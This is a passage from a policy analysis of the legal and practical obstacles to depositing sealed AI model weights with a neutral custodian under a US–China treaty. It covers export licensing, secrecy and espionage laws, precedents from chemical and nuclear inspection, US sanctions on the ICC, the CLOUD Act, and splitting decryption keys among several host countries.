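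The two reviews could take nine weeks, not counting the negotiations between them. The ban on early negotiation is awkward for escrow, because a developer would want to discuss liability, testing and the return of its drives before applying. The governments could avoid this problem by attaching a standard deposit contract to the treaty, which would leave the developer little to negotiate. They should also obtain the licence long before the delivery date, because a treaty that required delivery within 30 days of signing would put China in breach even if its officials met every deadline.

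The ministry promises "automatic licences" that would allow some exports almost as soon as the exporter files. For AI, these would cover open-source releases, computing centres that Chinese companies build and run abroad, chip manufacturing at foreign plants, joint research using foreign resources, and work on international standards. A company that installs a restricted model on its own cloud overseas could also qualify, because the ministry considers the risk relatively controllable.

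None of these is custody by a neutral body, though the company's own cloud comes closest. A Chinese developer could rent a locked room beside the depository, keep its drives there and hold the only key, and might then qualify for an automatic licence. But the developer would stay in control, as with a data embassy. Giving up more control would make the deposit more useful to the United States but weaken the case for an automatic licence.

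A model trained on core data could not be licensed for export. An automatic licence speeds up exports of restricted technology but does not permit exports of prohibited technology, so China would have to exempt the deposit from the export ban.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The ministry also offers easier treatment to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed this intergovernmental body at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025, and the government suggested basing the organization in that city. China presents it as a way for countries to cooperate on AI, coordinate their rules and help developing countries build capacity.

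In *Ministry of Commerce Explains the Revision of the Catalogue* (Xie and Huang, 2026), the spokesperson promises "more convenience and support" for technology exports between members. The exports must serve international cooperation on capacity building, technology sharing or joint rule-making. The promise is vague, with no deadline or guarantee of an automatic licence, and it does not lift the ban on prohibited technologies.

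A neutral depository would fit badly into this scheme. A sealed model gives its custodian no new capacity, and the parties share the technology only if they open the deposit. A lawyer could still describe the depository as part of joint rule-making, since it helps to enforce an agreement on AI. But the custodian would also have to be in a member state or count as a member itself. Making the depository part of the Shanghai organization might solve that, but the United States would probably still object to the custodian.

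The depository could still ask for similar treatment in its own name. The ministry has shown that it is willing to treat exports differently according to their purpose, and it could add treaty deposits to its list of automatic licences. I would ask for more than that, because automatic licences would leave the core-data ban in place and the ministry could withdraw them. The exemption might read:

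> The catalogue does not apply to a sealed deposit or key share that a developer sends to the Depository under the treaty, whatever data the developer used to train the model. No authority may require a licence or registration for an opening, test, transfer, return or destruction that the Depository certifies as authorized.

The ministry could grant this exemption in an announcement, but another announcement could repeal it immediately, just as No. 48 imposed registration on exports already under way. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which ratifies China's major treaties, should adopt the exemption when it ratifies the agreement. The exemption should be in a domestic legal act as well as in the treaty, because China's constitution does not say whether a treaty overrides a conflicting statute.

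Even that would depend on the government's continued consent. If the ministry blocked an export on national security grounds, neither the developer nor the United States could realistically expect a Chinese court to overrule the decision. The two governments should therefore exchange their exemptions, and copies of every permit still required, before either model leaves its country. Otherwise the United States could deliver its model to Geneva and then learn that China's still lacked a licence.

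## Secrecy laws that bar foreign deposit

The United States and China might be unable to send some of the agreed material abroad lawfully even with every export permit. An export licence allows an item to go to a particular place and user, but secrecy law determines who may have the information at all, and a licence office usually has no power over that. An American company sending classified military data to an ally, for instance, needs both a State Department licence and a disclosure decision from the agency that classified the data. A depository might also need a security agreement with the United States, and it could receive some nuclear information only if Congress changed a statute.

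Encrypting the file doesn't solve this. The American rule that excludes encrypted transfers from export controls covers only unclassified material. Agencies do send classified data over ordinary networks, using encryption approved by the National Security Agency (NSA), but the people at both ends have permission to read it. That is very different from giving a classified file to a custodian that will hold it for ten years, partly on China's behalf.

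### When AI material becomes secret

Most commercial models are not state secrets in the United States. President Obama's 2009 Executive Order 13526 sets four conditions for classifying information. An official with classification authority must make the decision, the information must fall into a listed category, and its release must be reasonably likely to damage national security. The government must also own or control the information, or have produced or commissioned it. A model that a company trained for its own customers, on data it gathered itself, would normally fail this last condition.

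An agency would almost certainly classify the weights of a model trained on intelligence reports at the same level as the reports, because the model may repeat passages from them. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs national security agencies to adapt commercial models, and allows them to customize or build their own where a commercial product is inadequate. It also orders exchanges of data and models across the agencies' separate secure networks, but does not mention weights.

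A model's records can be secret even when the model is sold to the public. In June 2026, an official said that an Anthropic model had found weaknesses in classified government systems (Associated Press, *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, 2026). Senator Mark Warner had told a hearing that the tool broke into almost all of those systems within hours. The logs of such a test would help an attacker far more than knowing that the test took place.

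Test scores raise a similar problem. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, created a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability. The NSA's director uses this process to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the threshold is also classified. A developer's training records could therefore contain a few classified results among millions of ordinary files, and someone with a security clearance would have to find them before the deposit.

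The same order set up a voluntary framework for giving the government and "trusted partners" early access to these models. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported in August that it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted in October that the framework was still unpublished and might prevent sharing models with foreign governments. A voluntary framework probably could not block a treaty deposit by itself, but a developer may have accepted terms that the treaty's negotiators have never seen.

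### American rules on disclosure

Nuclear information has its own secrecy rules under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which defines Restricted Data as information about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of the special nuclear material used in them, or the use of that material to generate energy. This information is secret from the moment it exists, even if no official has marked it, until the government declassifies it. The government has argued that the rule also covers private work. In 1979 it persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb that a journalist had pieced together from unclassified sources. It dropped the case after other publications printed similar material.

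A commercial model could therefore contain Restricted Data that nobody put there, if it had derived enough weapons physics from public papers. The act lets the president share such data with another nation under a formal agreement for cooperation, including to verify a treaty. A neutral depository is not a nation, so Congress would probably have to amend the act to name it.

Executive Order 13526 is more flexible about other classified information. It permits disclosure to foreign governments under certain conditions, and it counts an international organization of governments as a foreign government for this purpose. A treaty organization could qualify but a private foundation probably could not, which is another reason to prefer the former for anything sensitive. Disclosures of classified military information must also satisfy the National Disclosure Policy, which an interagency committee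 administers. The recipient must protect the information about as well as the United States does, and the disclosure must clearly benefit the United States. A depository with good physical security might meet the protection requirement, but the committee would find it harder to approve the presence of Chinese inspectors at an opening.

The espionage statutes apply to people rather than agencies. Under section 793 of the federal criminal code, anyone who wilfully gives national defence information to a person not entitled to receive it faces up to ten years in prison, even if the information is not classified. Section 794 covers delivery to a foreign government and allows a life sentence, or death in some cases. Prosecutors must show that the defendant intended the information to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, or had reason to believe it would. An American escrow deposit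 fits that description closely, because its purpose is to give China something it can use.

### Chinese secrecy law

China revised its Law on Guarding State Secrets in February 2024, effective that May. The law defines state secrets as matters of national security and national interest that officials have restricted to a limited group for a limited time, and it lists science and technology among the fields covered. Unlike American law, it does not require that the government own or control the information, so a private laboratory's model is easier to classify in China than in the United States.

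The revised law also requires agencies to protect data that become secret only when combined, even if each piece was harmless by itself. A large training dataset is an obvious candidate. This rule is separate from the proposed export ban on models trained on "core data", because a dataset could be a state secret whatever its class under the data security rules.

The law bars anyone from posting or shipping a document or device containing state secrets out of China. A person may carry one out only with approval from the competent department, so the drives would have to travel with an official courier. Staff who work with secrets also need approval to leave the country. China could therefore delay an opening without refusing it, by not letting its engineers travel to Geneva.

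Article 36 of China's Data Security Law of 2021 applies at a later stage. It bars organizations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body without the approval of the Chinese authorities. In serious cases, a company that does so can be fined up to 5 million yuan and lose its business licence.

A custodian is neither a court nor a police force, so Article 36 probably does not apply to the deposit. It could apply if a panel investigating an accusation of cheating asked a Chinese developer for training logs still in China, because the panel would hear evidence and give a ruling, much as a court does. The article would also stop the developer from sending those logs directly to a Swiss judge. The treaty should state that China approves the panel's requests in advance, or each one will require a separate negotiation.

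Article 111 of China's Criminal Law makes it a crime to illegally supply state secrets or "intelligence" to foreign organizations or individuals. The usual sentence is five to ten years, but the worst cases can bring life imprisonment or, under a related article, death. "Intelligence" includes unclassified, unpublished matters that affect national security. A developer in either country therefore cannot assume that an unmarked file is safe to hand over.

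### The chemical samples that may not leave the United States

The closest precedent for a ban on foreign deposit comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. OPCW inspectors can take samples at a chemical plant to check for banned substances. The convention calls for analysis on site where possible, but it allows inspectors to send samples to OPCW-approved laboratories, most of which are outside the inspected country.

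The U.S. Senate (1997) consented to ratification on 24 April 1997, subject to 28 conditions. Condition 18 required the president to certify, before the United States joined, that no sample collected in the country would go to a foreign laboratory for analysis. Clinton (1997) gave that certification in the same words in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*.

The White House does not seem to have fought the condition. *Chemical Weapons Convention*, a Congressional Research Service briefing from November 2003, reports that the original resolution had 33 conditions. The administration and Senate negotiators agreed on 28 of them, including the sample ban. The Senate struck the other five by separate votes before approving the convention by 74 to 26, seven more votes than it needed. An AI treaty would need the same two-thirds majority, and its supporters might trade away foreign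 deposit just as readily.

The convention forbids states to attach reservations to its articles, so the Senate imposed conditions on the president instead. Clinton accepted them without prejudice to the president's constitutional powers, which left the scope of the conditions partly open to dispute. Congress removed most of that doubt in October 1998 by putting the sample ban into a statute. The ban is still in Title 22 of the U.S. Code, alongside rules that require an FBI agent to accompany almost every inspection team and let the president reject individual inspectors without judicial review. Another section lets the president refuse an inspection altogether if it may threaten national security, a right the convention does not provide.

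According to the Congressional Research Service, these provisions were meant to protect national security and companies' trade secrets. A chemical sample can reveal how a plant makes its product, and the inspected company cannot control what a foreign laboratory looks for. The convention's supporters answered that other states would trust the results less if all the analysis happened in the United States, and might copy the restrictions. India did adopt a similar provision in *The Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000*, which lets its government refuse an inspection of a chemical weapons production facility on grounds of national security or economic interest. The economic ground goes further than the American exception, though India's provision covers fewer places.

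Sampling remained possible under the sample ban because American laboratories can also get OPCW approval, and at least two have. Inspectors could have a sample analysed at one of them, though other states would have somewhat less confidence in the result.

Model weights are more sensitive than a chemical sample because they are the whole product. The Senate would not let chemical samples go to Dutch or Finnish laboratories, so it would probably resist letting a frontier model go to Geneva. The depository's supporters could best reply that a laboratory analyses a sample as soon as it arrives, while a depository cannot read a sealed model. A statute modelled on the chemical one might still forbid sending either abroad, so supporters would need their own wording ready before the Senate began drafting conditions.

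### What inspection treaties do about secrets

Condition 5 of the Senate's resolution shows how the United States shares secret information with an international body it wants to help. The president may not give the OPCW any intelligence until intelligence agencies have set up procedures to protect it. Officials must remove anything that could reveal sources or methods and determine that a leak would do "no more than minimal damage" to national security. The director of central intelligence may waive these requirements for vital national security reasons, but must do so separately for each document or disclosure.

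A military AI model could hardly pass the damage test. Nobody could redact the secrets in it, because what the model learned is spread across all its weights. The director's waiver is a more useful precedent for a depository, because it shows that the Senate has accepted an exception for one named item, provided that a senior official signs for it and informs Congress.

The OPCW's rules cover both how it protects secrets and what happens if they leak. Its confidentiality annex is an integral part of the treaty, as the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Senate Executive Report 104-33* notes, so the organization cannot weaken it by changing an internal policy. Inspectors must take away as little information as they can. Staff sort what they receive into three classes of protection, and the director-general can discipline those who disclose it or waive their immunity. A special commission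 settles disputes over breaches involving both a state and the organization. But under the annex, the organization is not liable for its employees' breaches, which a developer with a $3 billion model would find hard to accept.

The Senate relied on Condition 16 as well as the annex. Under this condition, if an OPCW employee wilfully discloses an American company's confidential information and causes a loss, the director-general has about nine months to waive that person's immunity. Otherwise the United States withholds half its annual contribution until the matter is settled. This gives the director-general a strong reason to waive immunity, but a similar rule would be dangerous for a depository with only two large funders, because a dispute over one technician could leave it unable to pay its guards.

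Nuclear inspections offer a simpler approach. In its Additional Protocol with the IAEA, which took effect in 2009, the United States accepted wider inspections of its civilian nuclear activities but excluded all access to activities of "direct national security significance" and to associated places and information. The United States decides for itself what falls under the exclusion. The IAEA can accept this because the United States is a recognized nuclear-weapon state, so nobody expects the inspections to prove that it has no weapons. The same exclusion would weaken an AI agreement much more if the agreement limited both civilian and military models.

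### Four ways to handle secret material

The boldest course is to authorize the deposit in the treaty and again in each country's statutes. An American act would have to override the Atomic Energy Act, name the depository as an entitled recipient and tell agencies how to clear a deposit. China's legislature would need to grant the same authority under the secrets law. This would give each side a real copy of the other's most important models. It would be very difficult politically, because intelligence agencies and their allies in the legislature would fight it, and the Senate could remove the whole provision with one condition. It also carries a long-term security risk, because some secrets stay sensitive for 25 years or more, perhaps longer than the encryption would hold.

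The two countries could instead each keep their own sealed material at home. China and the depository would attach their own seals and cameras to an American vault, and the United States would do the same in China. Each side would store a hash of its file abroad and let inspectors check the seals regularly. Since the secret material would never leave the country or its owner's control, this would avoid most of the law on foreign disclosure.

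The weakness of relying on seals and inspections became clear in December 2002, when North Korea removed the IAEA's seals at Yongbyon, disabled the agency's cameras and expelled its inspectors. The next month, North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Removing the seals had raised the alarm, but nobody could do much in response. If American law applied its chemical weapons rules to the vault, the president could similarly turn inspectors away. The home state should give up that power for visits to the vault and protect the vault from its own courts and police, much as a host state would.

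Inspectors also need a way to test a secret model without learning its secrets. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on this problem for plutonium from dismantled weapons, whose exact composition and shape were classified. They designed equipment that measured the material behind an "information barrier" and showed the inspector only whether it met an agreed standard. They never used the system, partly because each side would have needed to trust that the other had not rigged the equipment. A computer that ran agreed tests on a model and displayed only a pass or fail would face the same difficulty, although a hash is easier to check than plutonium.

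Depositing only hashes or key shares abroad looks like the easiest option. An agency could probably clear a hash quickly, though it might object if the model's existence was secret, or if a new hash every month would reveal how often the military updated it. This option gives the other side the least, because it would have no file to test.

American agencies generally classify a key at the level of the information it protects, and they may treat a single share of the key the same way. China's Cryptography Law, in force since 2020, reserves two classes of encryption for state secrets and makes the encryption itself a state secret. Unless China permitted a public cipher for the deposit, the United States would have to rely on encryption that its experts could not inspect.

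The last option is to exclude military models. It needs the fewest legal changes, and both defence ministries would support it. But it would leave out some of the models the other side fears most, and it would give each government a reason to move civilian work into a military programme. Civilian and military models are already hard to separate in the United States, where NSPM-11 directs agencies to build on commercial products. A narrower exclusion would require the developer to deposit the commercial model and let the government withhold only its own changes. This would work well for light modifications, which engineers can often store as a separate file, but not for a model that an agency trained from scratch.

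NSPM-11 also conflicts with the strictest kind of agreement, in which states destroy their working copies. The memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system on which American forces depend. If China held a share of the only key to such a system, it could prevent its use.

A workable treaty would probably combine these options. Ordinary commercial models could go to the depository with statutory authorization, and secret ones could stay in their home country under foreign seals, with their hashes deposited abroad. Neither side should accept a complete exclusion unless the other at least declares how much computing power its military uses to train models.

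### Why the host cannot protect a depositor's employee

Suppose an engineer at an American developer flies to Geneva with drives containing a model and hands them to the depository. A year later, a new US administration decides that the model contained national defence information. Switzerland has promised not to search the vault or prosecute anyone for the transfer. The engineer can still be prosecuted after landing in San Francisco, because Switzerland can grant immunity only from its own courts. Any crime may also have been complete before the plane left California.

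The engineer could stay in Switzerland, which does not extradite people for political offences, a category that often includes espionage. But few engineers would accept permanent exile as part of the job. The treaty might not provide a defence either. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that American courts can enforce a treaty obligation only if the treaty itself makes it enforceable there or Congress passes a law to do so.

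The depository's staff could also be prosecuted under a depositor state's secrecy laws. In 1985 a federal judge in Boston ruled that the American espionage statutes could apply to Alfred Zehe, an East German physicist, for acts in Mexico and East Germany. A Swiss technician who took part in a disputed opening could face charges on a later visit to the United States. China applies its criminal law to its citizens abroad, and to some foreigners who harm the Chinese state. Staff therefore need immunity from the depositor states as well as from the host.

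For developers' employees, the answer is written permission from the agency with authority over the secret, backed by a statute. The United States and China could each enact the same clause:

> A person who delivers, receives, guards, tests or returns a deposit under a certificate from the competent national authority commits no offence under any secrecy, espionage or data law. Withdrawal of a certificate does not affect acts done before the person learned of the withdrawal.

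The clause would not protect an engineer who lied to get the certificate or slipped extra files onto the drives. Prosecutors would rightly insist on that exception. But the certificate should list each file by its hash so that an honest engineer can prove what the government approved.

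## Pressure from states outside the agreement, and dividing custody between countries

A treaty creates no duties for a state that has not consented to it. A certificate that protects an engineer from American and Chinese prosecutors therefore has no effect in a third state, and the host's promises don't bind that state either. Even if Switzerland promises that nobody will seize the vault, a judge in a third state could freeze any account the depository had there, and that state's government could forbid its companies to sell the depository anything.

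Bringing more states into the treaty would help, but the most dangerous pressure could come from a state that has already joined. The United States might promise never to search or seize a deposit, keep that promise, and still order American banks and software companies to stop serving the depository. China could recall its citizens from the staff or hold back spare parts. Either government might be tempted to apply such pressure if a panel had just decided to open its model, or if a new leader disliked the agreement.

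### The US sanctions on the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and similar offences. It has 125 member states, not including the United States. Its headquarters agreement with the Netherlands gives it much the same immunities as a depository would want.

In November 2024 the court issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister. President Trump responded in February 2025 with Executive Order 14203. According to regulations from OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office, Trump declared a national emergency over any attempt by the court to investigate or prosecute "protected persons", who include Americans and citizens of certain allies. Americans may not do business with anyone sanctioned under the order without the Treasury's permission.

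The administration first sanctioned the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan. It added four judges in June 2025, then two more judges and both deputy prosecutors in August. It also sanctioned Francesca Albanese, a United Nations expert who did not work for the court. It added two more judges in December. In August 2026 it sanctioned the court's president, Tomoko Akane, and a senior trial lawyer, according to AFP's *ICC says US sanctions 'flagrant attack' on court independence* (2026). By October the total was 17 judges and officials, according to Legal 500's *Weekly Sanctions Update* (2026). People often had only about a month to end their dealings with newly sanctioned judges. For example, OFAC (2026) gives a deadline of 17 January for the two judges listed on 18 December 2025.

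These sanctions disrupted the court's work even though they named only individuals. Khan lost access to his Microsoft email account in 2025. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court as a whole, but the court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package. Judges lost credit cards and accounts with American companies, and some European banks also refused to serve them. When the French judge Nicolas Guillou booked a hotel in France through an American website, the company cancelled the reservation within hours.

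On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the court itself. Quell reports in *'Piece by piece'* (2026) that the measure cuts the court off from American financial services, technology companies and the dollar. An American who handled the court's payroll could face 20 years in prison, according to DAWN (2026), an advocacy group that is suing the US government over the sanctions. Companies outside the United States have no duty to obey the order, but the United States can sanction them for helping the court. The Coalition for the International Criminal Court warns in its *Open Letter to the European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen* (2026) that European banks, insurers and technology companies face this risk.

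The full effects have not arrived yet, because the Treasury issued four general licences (temporary or limited permissions) on the same day. The most important lets people continue or wind down routine business with the court until 7 April 2027, including salaries, insurance and member states' contributions. Another covers telecommunications, cloud services and support for business software. The other two concern pensions and certain detainees. The court still has its software and income, but the Treasury can revoke any of these licences, so both depend on the permission of a government that says it wants to dismantle the court.

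### What the host and the European Union could do

The Netherlands has been a loyal host to the ICC, flatly rejecting a Russian request to extradite nine court officials (The Hague Insider, *US sanctions against ICC to take effect in six months*, 2026). The Dutch government could refuse Russia on its own, but to keep the court's money moving it needs banks, most of which also need access to dollars. In early November, The Hague Insider's *The Hague races to secure ICC payments as US sanctions deadline looms* (2026) reported that the government had only weeks to find a way to keep international payments flowing, a search Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen called "challenging".

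Berendsen told the ICC's annual meeting in December that the Netherlands wanted to reverse the US sanctions against the court and prevent new ones, and he urged the other member states to prepare concrete measures (Darroch, 2026, *Berendsen says Netherlands will fight US sanctions against ICC*).

The EU has a law for this situation. The Blocking Statute of 1996 forbids people and companies in the EU to comply with the foreign sanctions it lists. The EU wrote it in response to American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. Al-Haq's *Defending Justice* (2025), a brief from a Palestinian rights group that wants the EU to use the statute, acknowledges that governments have applied it rarely and inconsistently. After the EU updated the list in 2018 to protect trade with Iran, many large European companies left Iran anyway. A bank might rather pay a fine in Europe than lose access to dollars.

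That may explain why the European Commission has hesitated. The chairs of five European Parliament bodies asked it to activate the statute, according to The Brussels Times' *European Parliament condemns US sanctions on International Criminal Court* (2026). Reboul argues in *The Clock Is Ticking* (2026) that the Commission should act before the Treasury's licence expires. But Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, called the statute a last resort in November, according to EconoTimes' *EU Seeks to Keep ICC Operating* (2026). Anadolu Ajansı's *AB'nin UCM'yi ABD yaptırımlarından koruyacak "Engelleme Tüzüğü"ne ilişkin belirsizlik sürüyor* reports that, as of 4 December 2026, the Commission had issued a notice to encourage EU companies to keep serving the court but had not activated the statute or set a date for doing so.

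American courts might still intervene. Three International Criminal Court judges are suing to overturn the sanctions on them and the executive order itself, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*. In July 2025 a federal judge in Maine barred the government, on free-speech grounds, from enforcing the order against two American human rights advocates. A company that sold cameras or insurance to the depository would struggle to make a free-speech argument.

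### Preparing a depository for sanctions

The comparison with the ICC is imperfect. The United States never joined the court and has always rejected its power over Americans, but it would join the depository voluntarily, with its own model in the vault and a strong interest in keeping China's there. The US government would have good reason for restraint as long as it valued the agreement. If it lost interest, it could move from sanctioning one official to sanctioning the whole institution, as the Trump administration did with the ICC in 20 months.

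The depositors should therefore promise not to sanction the depository, its staff, its banks or its suppliers. Congress should put that promise in the same act that exempts deposits from export controls, and third states could make it in a short protocol of their own. These promises would not be completely reliable, so the depository should also be able to operate under sanctions for some time.

This is easier for a vault than for a court, because sealed drives need guards and a dry room but no investigators or witnesses. If the depository had 40 employees and cost $8 million a year to run, it could keep two years' expenses, $16 million, in Swiss francs at the Swiss National Bank. It should own its equipment, stock spare parts and use software that no company can switch off remotely. The staff would need help too, since the judges' troubles began with their personal accounts. The host could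 arrange for a bank with little American business to serve the staff.

A close relationship with the supplier's government is a poor substitute for these preparations. When the United States cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, Britain asked for an exemption and Washington refused, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). A depository that relied on one of those models to monitor its network would have lost access too.

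### The CLOUD Act and encrypted data

Data can also leak through suppliers. In 2013 US prosecutors obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin, and Microsoft argued that the warrant did not reach Ireland. Congress settled the question in 2018 with the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act, or CLOUD Act. When a cloud or communications provider under US jurisdiction receives a valid order, it must hand over the requested data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever it stores them. US jurisdiction can cover a foreign company that does enough business in the United States.

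Under the US CLOUD Act, an American warrant can reach data held in a Swiss data centre run by an American company. The provider can ask a judge to cancel an order that conflicts with foreign law, but the act's special procedure covers only countries that have an agreement with the United States, such as Britain. For other countries, the provider has to rely on judges' general willingness to respect foreign law. A Chinese provider would be no safer, because China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations to support intelligence work.

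Encryption helps a great deal if the provider does not have the key. The CLOUD Act does not require providers to be able to decrypt their customers' data, so a provider that stored only an encrypted model could hand over only an unreadable file. But many cloud services manage their customers' keys by default, and a warrant could then compel the provider to hand over both the file and the means of reading it.

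Even if the key is held elsewhere, investigators could learn when the file arrived and who uploaded it, and the provider could still close the account. These are further reasons to keep deposits off rented machines, and key shares should stay off them too. The depository should also assume that a foreign government may read any email it sends through an outside provider.

### When the host refuses or loses control

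The host can also block an agreed release. Suppose the United States and China agree to open a deposit in Geneva, and the Swiss government refuses because it fears the model will leak. Arbitrators might rule against Switzerland, but they could not force it to open the vault.

The United States has done something similar as host of the United Nations. Its 1947 headquarters agreement forbids it to impede people travelling to the UN on official business, but in 1988 it refused a visa to the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat, and the General Assembly moved its debate to Geneva. In 2025 it denied a visa to the Palestinian president, Mahmoud Abbas, who spoke by video. The General Assembly could work around its host because diplomats can fly elsewhere. A depository whose drives were locked in a vault could do so only if it had already put a copy in another country.

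A host may also lose control of its territory. In 1940 the Bank of France was holding about 200 tonnes of gold for Belgium. France shipped it to West Africa to keep it from the German army, but the Vichy government later handed it to Germany. France eventually replaced the gold. If a custodian let an invader copy a readable model, replacing the model would not repair the damage.

The depositor can also fall under someone else's control. After Germany occupied Prague in March 1939, it forced the directors of Czechoslovakia's national bank to order a transfer of about 23 tonnes of gold. The gold was in London in an account of the Bank for International Settlements, an international organization in Basel. The order looked valid, so the organization carried it out. A depository that obeyed every correctly signed certificate could make the same mistake. The panel should question the people who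 sign a release and be able to suspend the release if they appear to be acting under threat.

### Dividing the key among five hosts

The depositors could reduce all these risks by storing the encrypted model in several countries and dividing the key among them, so that any *k* of its *n* shares can open the deposit. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979.

For a threshold of three, the depositor hides the key in a quadratic equation. Suppose the key is 7 and the equation is *y* = *x*² + 2*x* + 7. The first three hosts receive the values of *y* at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 15 and 22. Three points determine a quadratic, so the three hosts together can calculate the key, which is the value of *y* at *x* = 0, as 3 × 10 − 3 × 15 + 22 = 7. Infinitely many quadratics fit any two points. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which two shares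 reveal nothing about the key.

Now suppose there are five hosts, any three shares can open the deposit, and each host has a 5% chance every year that someone coerces it into giving up its share. The figure is only an assumption. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least three hosts give way in the same year is:

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012

The risk of a forced opening is therefore about 0.12% a year, compared with 5% for a single host with the whole key. Blocking an agreed opening would also take three refusals, because two would still leave three shares. If each host has a 5% chance of refusing, the risk of obstruction is also about 0.12%.

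Other thresholds reduce one risk at the expense of the other:

| Shares needed, out of five | Yearly risk of a forced opening | Yearly risk of obstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 22.6% |

If an opening required all five shares, there would be more than a one-in-five chance each year that somebody could block it, even though the rule looks very secure. Requiring three is sensible unless the parties fear a blocked opening much more than an unauthorized one, or the reverse.

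These are yearly figures, but a stolen share remains usable in later years. Over ten years, each host has about a 40% chance of giving up its share at least once, and a thief who keeps every share has about a 32% chance of collecting three. The hosts can prevent a thief from combining shares stolen in different years by refreshing them annually, which changes every share but not the key. The ten-year risk then falls to about 1.2%. Export permits should cover these refreshes as well as the first delivery, or the hosts may need new permission every year.

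### Pressure on several hosts at once

The calculation's biggest weakness is that it assumes the hosts' risks are independent. Suppose three of the five hosts are allies of the United States. Each of the three still has a 5% yearly risk, but 2 percentage points of it now come from a single American campaign that would coerce all three together. The risk of a forced opening rises from 0.12% to about 2.05%, because the campaign alone would yield enough shares. If all five hosts always gave way together, the risk would be 5%, the same as if one host held the whole key.

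Eight governments, including those of Canada, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands, jointly objected to the ICC sanctions in October 2026. Five hosts chosen from that group would span three continents, but the pressure on them would not be independent, because they are all US allies whose banks need dollars. The June order against Anthropic is an even clearer example, since it cut off customers in every foreign country at once.

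No more than two hosts should therefore belong to the same alliance or depend heavily on the same power. Switzerland, Singapore, Kazakhstan, Brazil and South Africa would be a better mix than five NATO members, although American financial pressure could still reach all of them. Each host could reduce that pressure by giving its share to a public body, such as its central bank, and storing it on a device that needs no foreign service. If all five hosts kept their shares with the same American cloud company, one warrant could reach every share.

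Dividing the key also helps a host in an emergency. If an army were approaching the only vault, the staff would have to choose between destroying the deposit and risking its capture. With five hosts, the threatened one can erase its share and its copy of the file, and the other four can still open the deposit.

The protection ends when the parties agree to open the deposit, because a readable copy of the model then exists in one place, where the host state could seize it. The parties should choose the location only when they need it, and use a machine that erases the model after the test. The other side should also take part when the depositor first divides the key. Otherwise, the depositor could hand out five worthless shares, and nobody would know until the shares were needed in a dispute.

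### One site, two sites or divided keys

The next table compares three arrangements, using the same 5% assumptions and treating the risks as independent. With one site, a single host holds the encrypted file and the whole key. With two mirrored sites, each site holds both the file and the whole key. With divided keys, five hosts each hold a copy of the encrypted file and one share of the key.

| | One site | Two mirrored sites | Divided keys, three of five |
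|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy: yearly risk of a forced opening | 5% | 9.75% | 0.12% |
| Availability: yearly risk that hosts block an opening | 5% | 0.25% | 0.12% |
| Host agreements needed | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Export licences per model, if every destination needs one | 1 | 2 | 5 |

Two mirrored sites are a poor choice for storing readable weights, because either host can leak the model. They are much better for storing hashes, where the main risk is loss.

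Divided keys do best on both risks, but they need the most paperwork. Estonia's single agreement with Luxembourg took at least two years, so five full headquarters agreements could take far longer than the depositors are willing to wait. With the United States and China both depositing, the arrangement could require ten export licences, two for each host. US rules on passing keys abroad are a further obstacle, since any three foreign hosts could open an American model without American consent.

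The parties could save some of that work by storing the encrypted files in two countries and asking the other three to hold only a key share each. Those three would not need to host a vault or foreign inspectors. Each would need a short agreement that protects one small device, exempts it from court orders, and requires the host to use it when the panel certifies an opening. The risk of a forced opening would stay at 0.12%, but the two countries with the files could block an opening together, which would raise the risk of obstruction to about 0.3%.
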